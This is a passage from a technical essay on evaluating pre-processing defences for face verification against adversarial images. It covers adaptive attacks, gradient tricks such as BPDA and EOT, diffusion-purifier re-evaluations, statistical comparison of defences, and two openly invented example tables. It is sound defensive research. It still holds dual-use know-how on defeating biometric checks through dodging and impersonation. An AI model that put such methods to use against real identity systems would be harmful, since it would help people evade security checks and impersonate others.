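The easiest test for a pre-processing defence to pass is to attack the recognition model alone and then run the finished images through the defence. Mahmoudifar's thesis and the grey-box test of VeriFace both use this method. Carlini and colleagues consider it a bare minimum, and passing it in their view in no way suggests that a defence will withstand further attacks. Carlini and Wagner used it in 2017 only to show that some defences failed even against an attacker who didn't know about them, and they have since discouraged other researchers from citing that work to justify testing nothing harder.

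In a transfer test, the researcher builds the attack on a substitute for the defended system. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible, and suggest starting with the undefended version. Attacking the undefended model and then applying the defence is therefore a transfer test with an unusually good substitute.

An adaptive attack includes the defence in the search. With D(x, r) again standing for the distance between two embeddings, the dodger looks for

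x′ that maximises D(T(x′), r), with x′ in S(x)

If the system also cleans the enrolled photograph, T(r) replaces r. The attacker now sees what the defence does to each candidate image and can look for a change that survives it.

An adaptive attacker can always reuse an image from one of the easier tests, so a competent adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as the attacks in those tests. If it succeeds less often, the attack is flawed.

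### Why gradient attacks fail on pre-processing

A pre-processing defence has an advantage over an attacker who ignores it, because it changes the image after the attacker has finished. Running PGD on the whole system may not help the attacker much, since PGD needs gradients and the defence can make them useless.

Bit-depth reduction is a simple example. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves it in the same bin, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. PGD therefore leaves the pixel unchanged, even though a slightly larger change could push it into the next bin.

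Evaluators can replace such a step with a smooth version when they calculate gradients. They can also use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence on the image but calculates the gradient as if the defence had returned the image unchanged. This often works for denoising, because a good denoiser changes a clean image very little.

Randomness causes a different problem. Random resizing and padding puts the face at a different size and position each time, so a perturbation computed for one draw may fail on the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over H random draws:

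gradient ≈ (1/H) · Σₕ ∇D(Tₕ(x′), r)

An image that fools a randomised defence on most of the sampled random draws usually fools it on new draws too. Carlini and colleagues recommend first attacking the defence with its randomness fixed to a single draw. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it.

Diffusion purifiers add a third difficulty, because they may apply a large network hundreds of times, and software normally keeps every intermediate result in memory to calculate a gradient. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that their graphics processor ran out of memory after 150 steps for one small image, while the defence they were testing used 1,500 steps.

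Gradient checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest when calculating the gradient. The attack takes about twice as long, but its memory use no longer grows with the number of steps, and the gradients are exact. Before this became practical, researchers used approximations that could steer the attack in a poor direction and make the defence look better than it was.

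### Signs that an attack has failed

Carlini and colleagues list checks that can expose a faulty attack. The success rate should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%, since a dodger with no limit on changes could replace his photograph with someone else's. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack stopped too early. If random noise, or an attack that uses no gradients, succeeds on many pairs where PGD fails, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

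In VeriFace's removal table, PGD does worse than FGSM against every defence, although FGSM takes only one step and should be the weaker attack. The attacks were not aimed at the defences, so PGD's low figures are poor evidence of what an adaptive version could achieve.

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), which studies voices instead of faces, runs some of these checks before testing a defence. It first attacks four undefended models with 5 to 200 steps. Their equal error rates start between 0.20% and 1.25% and rise rapidly with the number of steps. The paper then considers black-box, white-box and adaptive attackers separately, so a good result against one cannot hide a bad result against another.

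Software is another source of error. Cinà and colleagues found that two implementations of the same attack, APGD, performed very differently, and they attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A defence can still be weak after passing every check, because the checks can find faults in the attacks already tried but cannot rule out a stronger one.

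### How the early input transformations failed

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) tested JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, total variation minimisation and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong grey-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers. They attributed its strength partly to randomness and to steps with no usable gradient.

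Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used BPDA and averaging to get around both, and accuracy with these transformations fell to 0%. Of nine defences claiming white-box security at one conference, seven relied on hidden or misleading gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly. According to Carlini and colleagues, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

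Many papers then began to include adaptive attacks, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose inventors had already attempted adaptive evaluations. They chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result shows that an evaluation described as adaptive can still use too weak an attack, but it doesn't estimate how many defences fail in general.

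### How do face defences compare when the attacker knows the model?

RobFR, from 2020, is still useful because it compares input transformations with adversarial training on faces. Yang and colleagues tested fifteen ordinary recognition models and nine defended ones, three with transformations and six with adversarial training. They ran dodging and impersonation attacks on pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild.

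The white-box tests used FGSM, MI-FGSM, the iterated attack BIM and Carlini & Wagner, which directly minimises the size of the change. The table gives the median change needed for success, in brightness levels out of 255. This is the largest change to any pixel value for BIM and the root-mean-square change over all pixel values for Carlini & Wagner, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

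| System | Clean accuracy | BIM, dodging | BIM, impersonation | Carlini & Wagner, dodging | Carlini & Wagner, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen undefended models | 98.2–99.7% | 1.06–1.78 | 0.77–1.41 | 0.54–0.85 | 0.39–0.71 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.02 |
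| Adversarial training with PGD | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 | 2.14 |
| Adversarial training with TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 | 2.51 |

JPEG compression seems to help against BIM, but with Carlini & Wagner both of its medians fall inside the range for undefended models. Part of this difference could come from how each attack limits the change to the image. But even with the same root-mean-square limit, BIM needed a median change of 1.36 for dodging, almost twice the 0.75 that Carlini & Wagner needed. The BIM results alone would therefore suggest protection that JPEG doesn't provide against a better search.

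Random resizing and padding did much better, and against Carlini & Wagner it came close to adversarial training. But the comparison is uncertain because Yang and colleagues do not explain how they calculated gradients through the transformations or whether they averaged over random draws. If they did not average, an attacker who did might need a much smaller change. The adversarially trained models have no added step that blocks gradients, so their results are probably closer to the true values.

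The protection from adversarial training comes with lower clean accuracy. The four other adversarially trained models had similar medians for BIM dodging, between 9.83 and 9.89, but their clean accuracy was only 85.0% to 88.9%.

In the black-box tests, Yang and colleagues built attacks on each of the fifteen ordinary models and tried them on the others with a budget of 8 levels. Attacks transferred well between models with related architectures, and small networks were the easiest to fool. To improve transfer, they covered small squares around randomly chosen facial landmarks at each step, which keeps the attack from depending on one part of the face. Attacks made this way succeeded against Microsoft's commercial service 76.7% of the time for dodging and 65.0% for impersonation, although the attackers knew nothing about its model.

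RobFR has no black-box success rates for the nine defended models, so it cannot show whether the transformations would stop a transferred attack more often than one aimed at them.

### Why diffusion purification has more than one success rate

A diffusion purifier first mixes the image with random noise:

x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

Here α depends on how far into the diffusion process the purifier goes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 before mixing. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and α is 0.9. A perturbation of 8 brightness levels is 0.063 on this scale, and mixing shrinks it to 0.060. The added noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the size of the perturbation. The purifier removes the noise in many small steps.

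The purifier draws new noise for every run and usually adds more during the denoising steps, so the same photograph produces a slightly different face each time. A pair near the threshold may match on one run and fail on the next.

Let pᵢ be the probability that a dodging attack succeeds on pair i in a single run. The results then depend on how many runs the system performs and how many attempts the attacker gets:

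average over single runs = (1/N) · Σᵢ pᵢ

majority vote over many runs = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[pᵢ > 0.5]

at least one success in n attempts = (1/N) · Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose the attack has a 90% chance of success on 20 of 100 pairs, a 20% chance on 30 pairs, and a 1% chance on the other 50.

| What the evaluator counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Average over single runs | 24.5% |
| Majority vote over many runs | 20% |
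| At least one success in ten attempts | 51.6% |

A test that runs the purifier once per pair estimates the 24.5% rate with a standard error of about 2.7 points from the noise alone. The 51.6% rate applies to a dodger who can submit the same image ten times and needs only one failed match. As with pooled attacks, this rate should be compared with a clean baseline from the same number of submissions.

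Voting doesn't always help the defender. If a better attack raises the chance of success on the middle 30 pairs from 20% to 60%, the single-run average becomes 36.5% but the majority-vote rate becomes 50%. Du and colleagues saw this effect on CIFAR-10 when they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications instead of using one. Averaging lowered the success rate of BPDA from 19.6% to 13.9%, but raised that of an attack with exact gradients from 54.3% to 57.3%.

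Results also vary between runs when the test is small. In three trials of the same attack on 60 images, Du and colleagues measured accuracies of 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one purification per image. With 50 purifications per image, the range narrowed to 55.0–58.3%.

### How did DiffPure's results change under better attacks?

The original DiffPure evaluation used an approximate method for calculating gradients and found 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 levels, which is a success rate of 29.4% over all images. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether that method and the standard attacks were the best available. *DiffAttack* (2023) identified unstable gradients, memory use and randomness as the reasons AutoAttack failed on diffusion purifiers, and added a loss that pushes purification off course at intermediate steps.

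Later comparisons show how much the measured rate depends on the attack. All of these results are for DiffPure's type of purifier on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, and they include images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack:

| Attack | Purifications per image in the final test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, tested by Du and colleagues | 50 | 13.9% |
| Approximate gradients, original DiffPure test | Single run | 29.4% |
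| DiffAttack, scored again by Du and colleagues | 50 | 38.4% |
| Exact gradients, Du and colleagues | 50 | 57.3% |

The original test used different images, so its row is less comparable with the others. Even so, the results for BPDA and exact gradients on the same defence differ by more than 43 points.

The second purifier in the MEFA experiments cleans images with an energy-based model. The model gives natural-looking images low "energy", and the purifier moves the input towards them in 1,500 noisy steps. Its inventors had reported 54.9% accuracy under BPDA. A slightly modified version had 49.8% accuracy under BPDA but only 6.1% when the attack used exact gradients, so the modification does not explain the fall.

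Researchers disagree about how to score images on which the defence fails only some of the time. Du and colleagues object to counting an attack as successful as soon as the defence fails on one random run, because it may classify the same image correctly on most other runs. When they tested DiffAttack's saved images 50 times each, the success rate was 38.4%, compared with the published 53.1%. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that a single run understates the danger from someone who can submit an image repeatedly.

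Both objections are reasonable, because they concern different attackers. An image that only occasionally fails to match is no use to a dodger who walks past one camera once, but it might help someone who can upload a selfie ten times. An evaluation should therefore allow as many attempts as the real system does. If an evaluator checks ten purifications after each of 100 attack steps and counts the attack as successful if any one of them fails, the attacker has had up to 1,000 chances, far more than most login systems would allow.

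*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) counts repeated attempts and corrects errors in earlier gradient code. In one case, rounding made the denoising network run at slightly different time steps when the software calculated the gradients. With these corrections and several purifications per image, accuracy fell below 17.19%, so more than 82% of attacks succeeded.

Kassis and colleagues also explain why purification offers less protection than it seems to. The diffusion model is meant to remove the attack by pulling every image back towards natural images, but it is itself a neural network, and an attack with accurate gradients can steer it towards an output that looks natural and that the classifier gets wrong. They found that special attacks such as DiffAttack and DiffHammer, designed around the purifier's supposed strengths, did worse than standard attacks with correct gradients.

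*DiffBreak* proposes a majority vote as a better defence, and the vote gave some protection against attacks with an ordinary size limit. Another attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, also defeated the vote. This attack limits how different the image looks to a viewer, not how much each pixel changes, so it does not disprove a claim about robustness to changes of 8 levels. An operator would still have to worry about it.

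*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an even lower figure for diffusion models, 16.8% accuracy, from a test that held the randomness fixed, which corresponds to an attacker who knows the random draws in advance. The test helps measure how much protection comes from randomness alone, but its result is too pessimistic for a purifier that draws fresh, secret noise each time.

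Some defence researchers have adopted stronger tests. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purifier, found earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and used exact gradients with many random draws. Others still approximate the gradients. *NADD* (2026) calls a shortened version of the denoising process the most precise gradient approximation, although exact gradients were already available. Its defence may therefore prove less robust than reported against a better attack.

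*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under DiffBreak's smooth attack, and considerably higher accuracy for the new defence it proposes. That result comes from the paper introducing the defence, and DiffPure also looked strong in the paper that introduced it.

All of these re-evaluations use image classifiers, and there seems to be no comparable one for a purifier in front of a face verification system. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, the closest work, comes from privacy research and describes portraits with alterations designed to survive purification. The researchers made these alterations using substitute recognition models, so this is a transfer attack, and its success rates do not show what an attacker with exact gradients could achieve.

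The classifier results may not carry over exactly to face verification, because a face system has a threshold, a front end and usually a second photograph, all of which affect the attack success rate. But gradients pass through a purifier in the same way whether the next network recognises animals or faces, so there is little reason to expect face purifiers to be immune to an attacker who knows the defence.

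### Is full knowledge a fair assumption?

Defenders sometimes reply that real attackers rarely know the recognition model, the purifier and all their settings. This fairly describes many attackers today. A bank worried about people using ready-made tools could reasonably want to know how often those tools work, and it would not learn that from testing an attack with exact gradients.

Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following a long-standing security principle. They reason that an operator cannot expect to keep an algorithm secret. Software on a phone can leak or be copied, and a published purifier is available to everyone. A defence may still rely on a secret if the operator can easily replace it and an attacker cannot learn it from the system's outputs. Fresh random noise meets both conditions, but a fixed hidden filter might not, because an attacker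 could work out its effect by submitting many images.

Assuming that the attacker knows the defence also makes results easier to use, because a system that resists such an attacker will also resist one who knows less and is allowed the same changes to the input. The reverse does not follow. Early input transformations resisted attackers who did not know about them, but not attackers who did.

Another reply is that a defence has value if it makes attacks take more effort, even if it cannot stop them. Most security measures work this way, but the researcher has to measure how much effort an attack takes. *Keep It Real* (2025) gives a rough example, an attack on a simplified purifier with nine diffusion steps. The attack succeeded on 55 of 64 images that the system had classified correctly, which reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. It took two powerful GPUs two days, or 96 GPU-hours.

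This works out at about 1.7 processor hours per successful image, or about $3.50 if an hour costs $2. That might discourage someone who wants to alter thousands of holiday photographs, but not someone who expects to empty a bank account. A longer purifier would cost more to attack, but it would also slow every genuine login.

The effort an attack takes tends to fall as tools improve. Kassis and colleagues sped up their attack by up to 41 times by processing the random draws in parallel and stopping once an attack succeeded. An attacker might also train a generator against the defended system, as AdvFaces does against an undefended one, and spread the training effort over many photographs. A claim about the effort required is therefore most useful as a curve of success rate against processor hours or number of queries, with the date and software stated.

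## How should pre-processing defences be compared?

Almost every choice in a test can favour one defence over another, so the evaluator should make those choices before seeing any results. She then has to check which differences between the defences' results are larger than chance would produce.

### Choosing the attacks

A comparison of defences should start with the threat model, because it determines which attacks belong in the test. The benchmark *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues) describes an attacker by the kind of change he makes, what he knows, whether he is dodging or impersonating, and whether he can compute a new perturbation for each photograph.

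Their results show that a label such as "black-box" is too vague. In one test, the attacker put stickers with adversarial patterns on faces, and a version of FaceNet had to identify each person from a group of 100. An attacker who knew only FaceNet's training data succeeded 1% of the time, and one who knew only its architecture succeeded 92% of the time. Attacks were also much less successful when photographs had to share a perturbation. Against VGGFace, another recognition network, PGD's success rate fell from 94% with a separate perturbation for each photograph to 15% when 20 photographs shared one. For a coloured pattern on a face mask, the rate fell only from 100% to 56%.

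The evaluator then chooses attack families by how they work. Kilany and Mahfouz divide attacks on face verification into physical objects, faint noise, and faces that a generative model has partly or wholly changed. These groups are too broad for testing a pre-processing defence, because resizing affects fine noise and smooth noise very differently. The defence's assumptions about the perturbation can guide a finer choice. Gu (2025) concludes that ordinary filters and JPEG compression work well against noise but not against other kinds of attack. A test of a denoiser therefore needs at least one attack that adds smooth noise and one that adds no noise, such as warping the face.

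Adding more versions of the same attack helps much less. Carlini and colleagues recommend replacing one of two near-identical attacks, such as BIM and PGD, with a different kind of attack. They prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks not adapted to the defence.

### Keeping one family out of training

At least one attack family should play no part in training the purifier, choosing its settings or deciding when to stop training. The same rule should apply to fixed transformations, because someone chooses the JPEG quality or the number of principal components, often by looking at attack results.

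DOA is a defence that trains a network on photographs partly covered by adversarial rectangles. Tong and colleagues applied it to five networks and tested each against attacks that differed from those in training, namely patterned spectacles, stickers and face masks. The defended VGGFace network still identified more than 70% of faces with spectacles or stickers, but the masks succeeded more than 70% of the time against VGGFace and three of the other networks. On the fifth, FaceNet, the success rate of the masks fell from 100% to 24%, but the defence worked considerably less well against spectacles and stickers.

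DOA changes the recognition network instead of the image, but a learned purifier can overfit in the same way. The results also show that testing on a single held-out family may make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is. A more thorough test trains one version of the defence without each family, then measures the success rate of attacks from the omitted family.

The versions trained without one attack family estimate how the defence would cope with an attack its designers had not thought of. They may be weaker on known attacks than the real product, which would be trained on all of them, but the evaluator can test the final product on those attacks separately. The missing family also has to differ substantially from the families used in training, since holding out PGD reveals little if the purifier has trained on FGSM.

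### Fixing the budgets

The evaluator chooses the budgets, and which one to use for the main comparison, before testing any defence. She might choose 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels, with 8 for the main comparison. Otherwise she could look at attack success across all budgets and report the one where her own defence has the largest lead.

Anyone comparing defences should also check the saved images against the attack's limit on pixel changes. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the largest change to any pixel in their attacked photographs. It was 16 levels, as intended, when they compared each photograph with a clean copy resized by the same interpolation method, but 53 when the clean copy was resized by a different method.

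AdvFaces and other attacks without a hard limit need different treatment. One option, which Carlini and colleagues suggest, is to set a limit afterwards and count every image that exceeds it as a failed attack. This makes success rates easier to compare, but it may understate the danger, since the attacker could have trained a generator to stay within the limit.

### Giving every defence the same conditions

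A comparison should test every defence on the same pairs of photographs with the same front end, but set the threshold separately for each one. The front end includes even how the software scales pixel values before recognition. When Parlayıcı and colleagues switched from the scaling in other researchers' code to the scaling published by each network's developers, success rates on individual networks changed by up to 25 points. The changes largely cancelled out in the average over four networks.

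Every attack should also have the same limit on computation. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, gives each attack the same number of passes through the model, counting both those that compute an output and those that compute a gradient. It also keeps the best image each attack finds within that limit, whereas many attack libraries return the last one.

To compare defences at equal attack effort, it is fairer to run each attack until more steps stop helping, and to report the computing time separately. If every attack had the same running time instead, a slow purifier would face fewer steps and look stronger just because it is slow. Carlini and colleagues note that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. An attack on a randomised defence may also need extra passes to average over the defence's random draws.

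Designers also tend to know their own defence best, which can bias a comparison in either direction. They may attack it more skilfully than its rivals, or stop trying once it looks good. If another researcher has already broken a rival defence, the table should use the result of the stronger attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claimed 99% accuracy and later fell to 80%, and they consider the original figure wrong.

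### Separate people for training, tuning and testing

The evaluator divides the photographs into three groups by person, so that nobody appears in more than one. She trains the purifier on the first group, chooses its settings and threshold on the second, and measures the success rates on the third. If the same person appeared in two groups, the purifier could learn to restore that person's face and would seem to work better on new people than it does. This may have happened with VeriFace.

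Every comparison should include two baselines, the undefended system with the same resizing steps as the defended one, and a plain transformation such as JPEG compression, tuned as carefully as the new defence. A purifier that takes a second per photograph should do clearly better than a filter that takes a few milliseconds. If the defence has several parts, the comparison should also test each one separately.

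### How precise is an attack success rate?

A test uses a sample of all the pairs a system might meet, so another sample would give a slightly different rate. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of a rate p measured on N pairs is

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / N]

The measured attack success rate is within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. Tong and colleagues used 100 photographs in their verification tests, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points for rates near 50%. Against FaceNet, PGD succeeded on 55% of these photographs and the mask attack on 62%, a difference too small to establish which attack was stronger.

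VeriFace's test used 3,000 pairs. For the AdvFaces success rates of 14.03% with VeriFace and 15.07% with patchwise principal components, the standard errors are 0.63 and 0.65 points. For the difference between two independent rates, the squared standard errors add up:

standard error of the difference = √(0.63² + 0.65²) ≈ 0.91 points

The same calculation for all three attacks gives:

| Attack | VeriFace | Patchwise | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
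|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFaces | 14.03% | 15.07% | 1.04 points | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| PGD | 1.77% | 2.63% | 0.86 points | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| FGSM | 6.5% | 9.8% | 3.3 points | 0.71 | 4.7 |

Chance alone could easily produce the difference on AdvFaces, but the lead on FGSM is far too large for that. The result for PGD is borderline, particularly because making three comparisons raises the odds of a lucky result.

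With independent samples, Sayed and colleagues would have needed about 18,000 pairs per defence for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at these rates. Researchers can do this calculation beforehand to avoid running a test too small to answer their question.

### Comparing two defences on the same pairs

The calculation above treats the results for the two defences as separate samples, but both defences were tested on the same pairs. Some pairs are easy or hard to attack whatever the defence, so the only evidence about which defence is better comes from pairs where the attack succeeds against one and fails against the other.

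AdvFaces succeeded on 421 pairs with VeriFace and 452 with the patchwise method. The published table does not show how far these pairs overlap. Here are two invented ways they could, both consistent with the totals:

| Outcome of AdvFaces | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against both defences | 380 | 250 |
| Succeeds only against patchwise | 72 | 202 |
| Succeeds only against VeriFace | 41 | 171 |
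| Fails against both | 2,507 | 2,377 |

McNemar's test uses only the second and third rows. If the defences were equally good, each pair in those rows would be equally likely to fall in either one. With the large overlap there are 113 such pairs, split 72 to 41, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time. With the small overlap there are 373, split 202 to 171, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

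VeriFace's lead on AdvFaces could therefore be well established or quite possibly luck, depending on results that the paper does not give. If b and c are the numbers in the second and third rows, the difference in standard errors is roughly

(b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b − c is 31, so the lead would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level if the two defences had different outcomes on fewer than about 250 pairs. Publishing the outcome for every pair would let readers check this.

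Parlayıcı and colleagues use an exact McNemar's test to compare front ends. They run it separately for each recognition network, because an average over four networks can look convincing even if there is no effect on one of them.

### When the same person appears in several pairs

McNemar's test still assumes that different pairs are independent, which is often false for faces. A man with a beard and heavy glasses may be easy to attack in all his photographs. Only 1,680 of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, the collection used to test VeriFace, have more than one photograph, so any 3,000 same-person pairs from it must include some people more than once.

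Take an extreme case with 3,000 pairs from 300 people, ten pairs each. If an attack always succeeds on all ten of a person's pairs or on none, the test has only 300 independent results. The standard error of a 14.03% success rate is then 2.0 points instead of 0.63. More generally, with m pairs per person, the standard error grows by a factor of

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. With ten pairs each and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error nearly doubles, to 1.2 points. Adding more photographs of the same people helps less than adding new people.

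Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) studied this problem for ordinary face verification in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*. They simulated two algorithms with the same underlying false match rate of 10%, using 50 people with five images each. Confidence intervals that didn't account for each person appearing in several images wrongly suggested that one algorithm was worse.

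Resampling by identity avoids this mistake for same-person pairs. The researcher draws people at random from the test set, with replacement, until she has as many as she started with. She includes all of a person's pairs each time that person is drawn, then calculates the difference between the two defences. She repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval. Because both defences' results for a pair stay together, the method also accounts for their being tested on the same pairs.

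Impersonation is more complicated because each comparison involves two people. An older method includes a comparison whenever either person is drawn. Fogliato and colleagues prove that this underestimates the uncertainty in the false match rate. Among other methods, they recommend the vertex bootstrap, which weights each comparison by the number of times one person was drawn multiplied by the number of times the other was. If one was drawn twice and the other three times, their comparison counts six times, and if either was not drawn, it is left out. The same reasoning applies to attacked pairs. A test in which 1,000 attackers all impersonate the same four people provides little evidence of how easy a fifth would be to impersonate.

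Resampling fails when successes are very rare. If an attack never succeeds in 3,000 attempts, it never succeeds in any resample either, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, adjusted for repeated people:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, and n is the effective number of independent comparisons, which the researcher estimates from how much the results vary between people. With no successes in 3,000 independent pairs, the true rate could be as high as 0.13%. If the pairs come from 300 people and n is 300, it could be as high as 1.3%.

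In tests with police photographs of 50 people, all the intervals that Fogliato and colleagues tried, including those from this method, too often failed to contain the true false non-match rate when that rate was 1%. They suggest that people photographed on the same day may share a camera and lighting, which makes different people's results related. The intervals also account only for the choice of people tested. A purifier retrained from a different random start might do better or worse, so a careful test repeats the training a few times.

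### Why the highest rate is usually too high

The highest of several measured success rates tends to be an overestimate because of chance. If six attack families each have a true rate of 14% and their errors are independent, the measured worst-family rate is too high by 0.8 points on average with 3,000 pairs per family, and by 4.4 points with 100. The bias is smaller if one family is clearly the worst, or if all the attacks use the same pairs and their errors rise and fall together.

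An evaluator can avoid the bias by finding the worst attack family on half of the people in the test set and measuring its success rate on the other half. This leaves fewer people for the final measurement, so it works best with a large test set. With a small one, it is better to test every defence on the same families and pairs, so that the bias is at least similar for all.

Reporting the lowest of several measured rates makes a defence look better than it is. Suppose an engineer tries ten equally good settings of a purifier on separate samples of 3,000 test pairs and reports the best result. If the true rate is 14%, the reported rate would be about one percentage point too low on average, which is as large as VeriFace's lead on AdvFaces. Choosing the setting on a separate group of people removes this bias.

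### What a results table could look like

The next two tables give invented figures for four systems tested at a false match rate of 0.1%, with a budget of 8 levels for the gradient attacks. The generated attack alters makeup. The warping attack moves parts of the face, and the engineers did not use it to train or tune any of the defences. The attacks in the three family columns target the undefended network, while the adaptive attack is a gradient attack on the complete system. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which a full table would give for every rate.

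This is the table for dodging:

| System | Clean false non-match rate | Gradient | Generated | Warping (held out) | Worst family | Per-pair worst case | Adaptive attack | Added time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 1.0% (0.6–1.7) | 96% | 88% | 64% | 96% | 98% | 96% (95–97) | 0 ms |
| JPEG | 1.4% (0.9–2.2) | 41% | 57% | 63% | 63% | 79% | 93% (92–94) | 2 ms |
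| Fast purifier | 1.8% (1.2–2.7) | 6% | 15% | 45% | 45% | 49% | 81% (79–83) | 15 ms |
| Slow purifier | 4.5% (3.5–5.8) | 18% | 22% | 30% | 30% | 39% | 52% (49–55) | 900 ms |

And this is the one for impersonation:

| System | Gradient | Generated | Warping (held out) | Worst family | Per-pair worst case | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 90% | 35% | 12% | 90% | 91% | 90% (88–92) |
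| JPEG | 28% | 24% | 11% | 28% | 39% | 84% (82–86) |
| Fast purifier | 3% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 33% (30–36) |
| Slow purifier | 7% | 9% | 6% | 9% | 15% | 36% (33–39) |

A phone maker worried about strangers unlocking a phone would read the impersonation table first. There, adaptive attacks succeed against the two purifiers at similar rates, 33% and 36%, so the fast purifier is the better choice because it is much more convenient. It would wrongly reject someone who unlocks a phone 50 times a day about once a day. The slow one would do so more than twice a day and add almost a second to every attempt. But a skilled attacker who could feed an altered image to the phone would still get in about one time in three, so the phone maker also needs to make it difficult to feed in altered images.

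An online casino might compare each new customer's uploaded selfie with a watchlist of 20 banned customers. Its main concern is dodging, and a one-second wait is acceptable. Adaptive dodging succeeds 52% of the time against the slow purifier and 81% against the fast one, but the slow purifier misses 4.5% of banned customers who upload an ordinary photograph, compared with 1.8% for the fast one. If all attackers use the adaptive attack, the slow purifier catches more banned customers overall when more than about 9% of banned customers attack. If they all use the ready-made warping attack, the threshold is about 15%. A casino that expects the share of attackers to be below the relevant threshold should choose the fast purifier too.

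The size of the watchlist also matters. At a false match rate of 0.1%, about 2% of honest customers would match someone on a list of 20. On a list of 1,000, about 63% would, assuming independent comparisons. With the longer list, the casino would need a much lower false match rate and therefore a stricter threshold, which makes dodging easier. It would need a new table at that threshold before choosing a defence.

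### When to add a mean

In the dodging table, the mean over the three families is 22.0% for the fast purifier and 23.3% for the slow one. Ranking by the mean would put the fast purifier first, although the slow one does better on the worst family, the per-pair worst case and the adaptive attack.

A mean is still a useful extra column if the evaluator chose the families in advance, states their weights, and keeps dodging and impersonation separate. The same table should include the rate for each family, the worst-family rate, the result under adaptive attack and the false non-match rate on clean images, so that readers can see what the mean leaves out.

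The mean also needs its own confidence interval, which can be narrower than those of the individual rates. If the two defences' results are independent, VeriFace's lead of 1.73 points on the mean is at least 2.6 standard errors, even if the errors for the three attacks are correlated. That lead is therefore probably real, although the lead on AdvFaces alone may be due to chance.
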